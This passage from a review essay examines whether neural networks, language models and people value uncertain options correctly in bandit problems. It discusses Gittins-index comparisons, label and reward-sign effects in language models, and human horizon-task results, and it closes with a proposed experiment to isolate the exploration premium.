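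Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made the first direct test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-option bandit tasks, in episodes of 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the networks' probabilities for the next observation became almost identical to the exact Bayesian ones. This shows that a network can learn the right beliefs, but not whether it will give up reward for information, because the prediction tasks had no rewards to give up. In the bandit tasks, which used a discount factor of 0.95, they compared the networks with a learner that always chose the option with the highest Gittins index (the safe reward that would be just as good as trying the option).

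For each bandit task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared each one's average total reward over 500 episodes with that of the Gittins learner. After training, the rewards were virtually indistinguishable. The ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. When the episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20, the networks still lost about as little reward as the Gittins learner. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

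This is good evidence that training can produce near-optimal play, but it tests the premium only indirectly, because a learner can earn almost the optimal reward with the wrong premium. In the two-choice problem with a uniform prior, if the safe reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each problem, the Bayes-optimal learner earns 1.259 on average and a learner with no premium earns 1.257. The two make different choices only when the safe reward is between 0.500 and 0.556, and near the top of that range the choice hardly matters. Ignoring the premium loses more over 20 steps, so the networks' near-optimal rewards do suggest that they explored, but don't show that they would stop exploring at the right safe reward.

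The run at 30 steps has a similar weakness. By step 20 a learner has usually settled on an option, so few of the extra ten choices depend on the premium. The comparison learner is also slightly wrong for this task because the Gittins index doesn't account for an episode's fixed end.

Mikulik and colleagues also found that a second, smaller network could reconstruct the exact learner's counts of successes and failures from the trained network's memory. In the bandit tasks, however, this worked about as well on an untrained network, probably because a large random network already stores each sequence of results in a distinct form. The reconstruction therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to track its uncertainty.

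### Language models trained to play bandits

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on bandit problems. The models of that time mostly stuck with options that had given good rewards so far, though GPT-4 did better with carefully designed prompts. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models with two instructions. When told to maximize total reward by pulling the best option, the models often committed early to a poor one. They explored more effectively when told to maximize total reward by *finding out* which option was best. But a model could follow the second instruction without weighing what the information was worth, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that the models valued uncertain options above their expected reward.

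To test what training adds, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 with three and seven billion parameters, on bandits with five options. One method trained the model to copy worked examples of UCB, the confidence-bound algorithm. The others used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model with the bandit's own reward, a less noisy version of it, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's. Training runs lasted 50 steps, and test runs lasted 300.

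The table gives results for the larger model on problems like those it trained on, with normally distributed option means and rewards. A greedy choice takes the option with the highest average reward so far. The last column counts the test runs, out of 64, in which the player never chose the best option from step 50 onwards.

| Player | Average reward, first 50 steps | Average reward, 300 steps | Greedy choices, first 50 steps | Runs that abandoned the best option |
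|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 90% | 16 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 83% | 2 |
| Model before bandit training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 49% | 0 |
| Trained on UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 84% | 4 |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 78% | 1 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85% | 5 |

Training clearly improved the model's play, and the improvement lasted through test runs six times as long as the training runs. Chen and colleagues also conclude that training made the model too greedy, because it abandoned the best option more often than before. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages in their paper, because the differences amount to a few runs out of 64. Before training, the model avoided this failure only because it never settled on any option, and it earned much less. Even a Bayes-optimal learner would sometimes abandon the best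 option, especially if it planned for only 50 steps.

In the first two rows, a player that never explored on purpose earned as much over 50 steps as UCB, so reward alone is again not enough to tell whether a player explores on purpose.

A formula that the model learned is more informative. The version rewarded for matching UCB came to describe its choices, in 98 per cent of its written explanations, as taking the option with the highest value of

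average reward + C × √(log(n + 1)/n),

where n is the number of times it has played that option. UCB's own bonus has the logarithm of the total number of steps inside the square root, so it keeps growing for an option that the player ignores. Chen and colleagues blame the greediness on this difference. But the Gittins index also stays fixed while an option goes unplayed, so a bonus that doesn't grow isn't a mistake in itself.

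The size of the bonus is the bigger problem. Suppose the first reward from an option is −1. With C at 0.5, the value that Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the learned formula scores the option at −0.58 for as long as it goes unplayed. UCB scores it at −0.01 at step 50 and 0.19 at step 300. For a Bayes-optimal learner with the right prior and 50 choices left, the earlier floor and ceiling put its break-even value between 0.11 and 0.55. The learned formula therefore gives up on the option too easily. (The model didn't follow its formula exactly. It often miscalculated the logarithm, and when it departed from the formula it usually made the greedy choice.)

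None of these tests varied only the horizon or only the uncertainty. The prompt listed how often the model had played each option and the average reward, but not how many choices remained. The model's good results on longer runs therefore don't show that it adjusts its premium for uncertain options to the horizon.

### What labels do to exploration

Language models also bring their own beliefs to a bandit problem. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite choose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the options' names. In the main results rewards had no noise, so trying an option once revealed its reward. The study measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

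When the options had random strings as names and the prompt called the task a bandit problem, the models' regret was between 0.15 and 0.29, compared with 0.15 for UCB. Austin and colleagues then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Regret rose to 0.79 for both OLMo and Qwen3, but only to 0.27 for Gemini. In a version of the task about recommending clothes, OLMo's regret reached 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time.

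A Bayesian learner may reasonably treat an option's name as evidence about its reward, although Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice. If the learner firmly believes that the option called "Highest" is the best, and that option gives 25, it should expect even less from the others and keep choosing "Highest". OLMo chooses as a Bayes-optimal learner with that mistaken prior would. The experiment shows that names change what these models expect, which makes it harder to measure a premium on any task with meaningful names.

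Negative rewards had a similar effect. OLMo and Qwen3 were much more likely to try another option after a first reward below zero than after one above it, even when the two rewards were close together. Subtracting a constant from every reward would leave the premium unchanged if the learner's prior moved down with the rewards. But a learner that still expects positive rewards will try another option after a negative one, like Powell and Ryzhov's seller with a prior mean that is too high. Austin and colleagues ran only ten repetitions of each main condition. They varied the noise in the rewards as a check, but not the horizon, and they could not change the width of a model's prior separately from its mean.

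### When information costs nothing

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with language models in 36 conditions. Each game had four buttons that lit up red or green. One lit up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased button. In some rounds up to three buttons were unavailable.

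An exact player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games, and people succeeded in about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best models. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall into losses from pressing uninformative buttons and losses from drawing the wrong conclusion from what the buttons showed. People lost 1.5 percentage points through poor sampling and 5.8 through poor conclusions, while the language models that reasoned at length before answering lost 5.1 through sampling and 2.9 through conclusions. Longer reasoning improved the models' conclusions by 10.9 points on average but their sampling by only 3.0.

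These results don't measure a premium, because pressing a button earns nothing and so the player gives up no reward to learn. Varying the horizon from 2 to 15 rounds couldn't change that. The best button to press is also the one most likely to be biased, so a player never has to choose between a promising button and an informative one. The experiment does suggest that a language model might explore badly even if it valued information correctly, because it may choose the wrong things to look at.

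### People and the horizon task

Psychologists have used bandit problems for decades to test whether people favour uncertain options, with mixed results. Robert Meyer and Yong Shi (1995) and Michael Lee and colleagues (2011) found signs that they do, but Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2006) did not. One reason is that people tend to choose options that have given high rewards, so they learn most about those. In ordinary bandit data, the options that remain uncertain are mostly ones that looked bad, which makes a preference for uncertainty hard to detect.

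Wilson, Geana and colleagues designed the horizon task to avoid this (*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, 2014). Participants play many short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, which are split between the machines either one and three or two and two. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. Researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game, because at that point the games differ only in their horizon, the number of choices left.

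*Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* uses numbers typical of later studies. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 8 points, one machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. If a Bayesian player starts with no idea of the averages, its belief about the machine it has seen once has a standard deviation of 8 points, and its belief about the other has a standard deviation of 4.6. If it has six choices left but must stick with one machine after the first, it should choose the less familiar machine even when that machine's observed average is up to about 3.9 points lower. With one choice left, it should choose the machine with the higher observed average.

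Wilson and colleagues found that participants sought more information when they had six choices than when they had one, as theory predicts, and that their choices also became more variable. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, confirmed both effects in pooled data from 1,392 people. They used each participant's choices to estimate an "information bonus", which measures how strongly that person favours the machine seen only once. The bonus was larger on average with six choices than with one, and the test statistic of 15.74 leaves no real doubt about that. It also implies that the average increase was about 0.42 times the standard deviation of the increases across participants. If the increases were normally distributed, about a third of participants would have shown no increase, though some of that spread must come from noise in each person's estimate. The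 test doesn't establish whether the average increase was close to the 3.9 points that theory suggests.

Comparing horizons also helps control for attitudes to unknown odds. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will avoid the less familiar machine at either horizon, so *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses behaviour with one choice as a baseline. This mostly works, but the ambiguity-averse learner in the earlier table raised its break-even value by 0.076 between one choice and three, compared with 0.091 for a learner without that aversion.

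### Noise that the theory doesn't predict

The increase in variability is harder to reconcile with Bayes-optimal choice. When participants have seen each machine twice, both machines have the same premium, so the optimal player picks the one with the higher average whether one choice remains or six. People pick the one with the lower average more often when six choices remain.

Luo and colleagues tested whether these choices only look random because the usual model is too simple. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict participants' first free choices. The networks fitted the data better than the standard model, but people were still less predictable at the long horizon, when they had six choices left. Without information about who was playing, the networks predicted 81 per cent of choices at the short horizon and 73 per cent at the long one. Adding each participant's identity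 raised the long-horizon figure only to 76 per cent, and the gap between horizons was already present in participants' first games. The extra variability may still follow a pattern not visible in the data the networks received.

Predictions also became more accurate over the six choices. Luo and colleagues attribute this to exploration declining as the horizon shrinks, which fits the deadline effect. But participants also see more rewards as the game goes on, which makes the better machine more obvious, so some of the improvement would occur even if exploration didn't depend on the horizon.

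Random choices can still help a person who finds the exact plan too hard to work out, since they sometimes lead to useful discoveries. They aren't a premium, because they don't favour the more informative option. Other studies also separate random exploration from information seeking. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetic stimulation of the brain affected only information seeking. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that information seeking is related to how steeply a person discounts later rewards. The Gittins index also has a discount factor, but the timescales are very different. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, participants completed 144 games in 30 to 45 minutes, or one every 13 to 19 seconds. Someone who discounts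 rewards over weeks has no reason to discount a reward that comes a few seconds later, so a broader trait such as patience may explain the link.

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the horizon task to GPT-3 in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* and found no sign that the model favoured informative options. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) repeated the task with different prompts and temperatures, and *CogBench* (2024) included it in a set of psychological tests for language models. The experimenter chooses the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, so variable choices reveal little about the model's own exploration. The shift towards the less familiar option is the better measure. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

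### Asking people for their break-even value

A laboratory experiment in Anderson's 2012 work on ambiguity aversion measured the break-even value more directly. It elicited participants' Gittins indices for six two-option bandit problems and the amount they would pay to learn an option's true mean. Their indices were significantly lower than optimal, but they would pay significantly more than the optimal amount for the information.

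This combination fits ambiguity aversion, because a person who dislikes unknown odds will value the uncertain option less but pay extra to have the uncertainty removed. Indifference to information would not easily explain it. Together with the horizon task, these findings suggest that people's willingness to try an uncertain option rises with the number of choices left, as it should, but starts from too low a level.

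### A test that would isolate the premium

None of these experiments varied the safe reward, the horizon and the prior width separately while making sure the learner knew all three. A researcher who doesn't know the learner's prior can't calculate the correct break-even value, and so can't tell whether the learner has the wrong premium or unusual beliefs.

The two-choice and three-choice problems suggest a design that would work for networks, language models and people alike. The learner first sees many options whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it can learn the prior. It then gets a new option, a stated safe reward and a stated number of choices. The researcher varies the safe reward to find the value at which the learner picks the new option half the time. In a second condition, the learner has already seen two successes and two failures from the option,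 which leaves the posterior mean at 0.5 but narrows the belief. The correct break-even values are:

| Choices left | Untried option | After two successes and two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.540 |

Other explanations predict different patterns. A learner with a fixed bonus for unfamiliar options would have a break-even value above 0.5 even with one choice left. A learner that only chose more randomly at long horizons would have a break-even value of 0.5 in every row and would choose less consistently around it. Ambiguity aversion would lower the break-even values in the first row, and lower them more for the untried option.

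A third condition would show the learner how the new option would have turned out even when it takes the safe reward, which should bring the break-even value back to 0.5 at every horizon. A learner that still preferred the uncertain option would be responding to novelty or to the length of the game, not to the value of what it could find out. Tests of language models would also need options with meaningless names, and a check that adding a constant to every reward, including those in the examples that establish the prior, doesn't change the choices.

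Differences of a few hundredths are hard to detect in noisy choices, but a jackpot option would produce much larger ones. With a 10 per cent chance of a jackpot, the break-even value rises from 0.10 with one choice left to 0.53 with ten. A difference of that size would show even in quite erratic choices if the learner valued the option at close to these break-even values.
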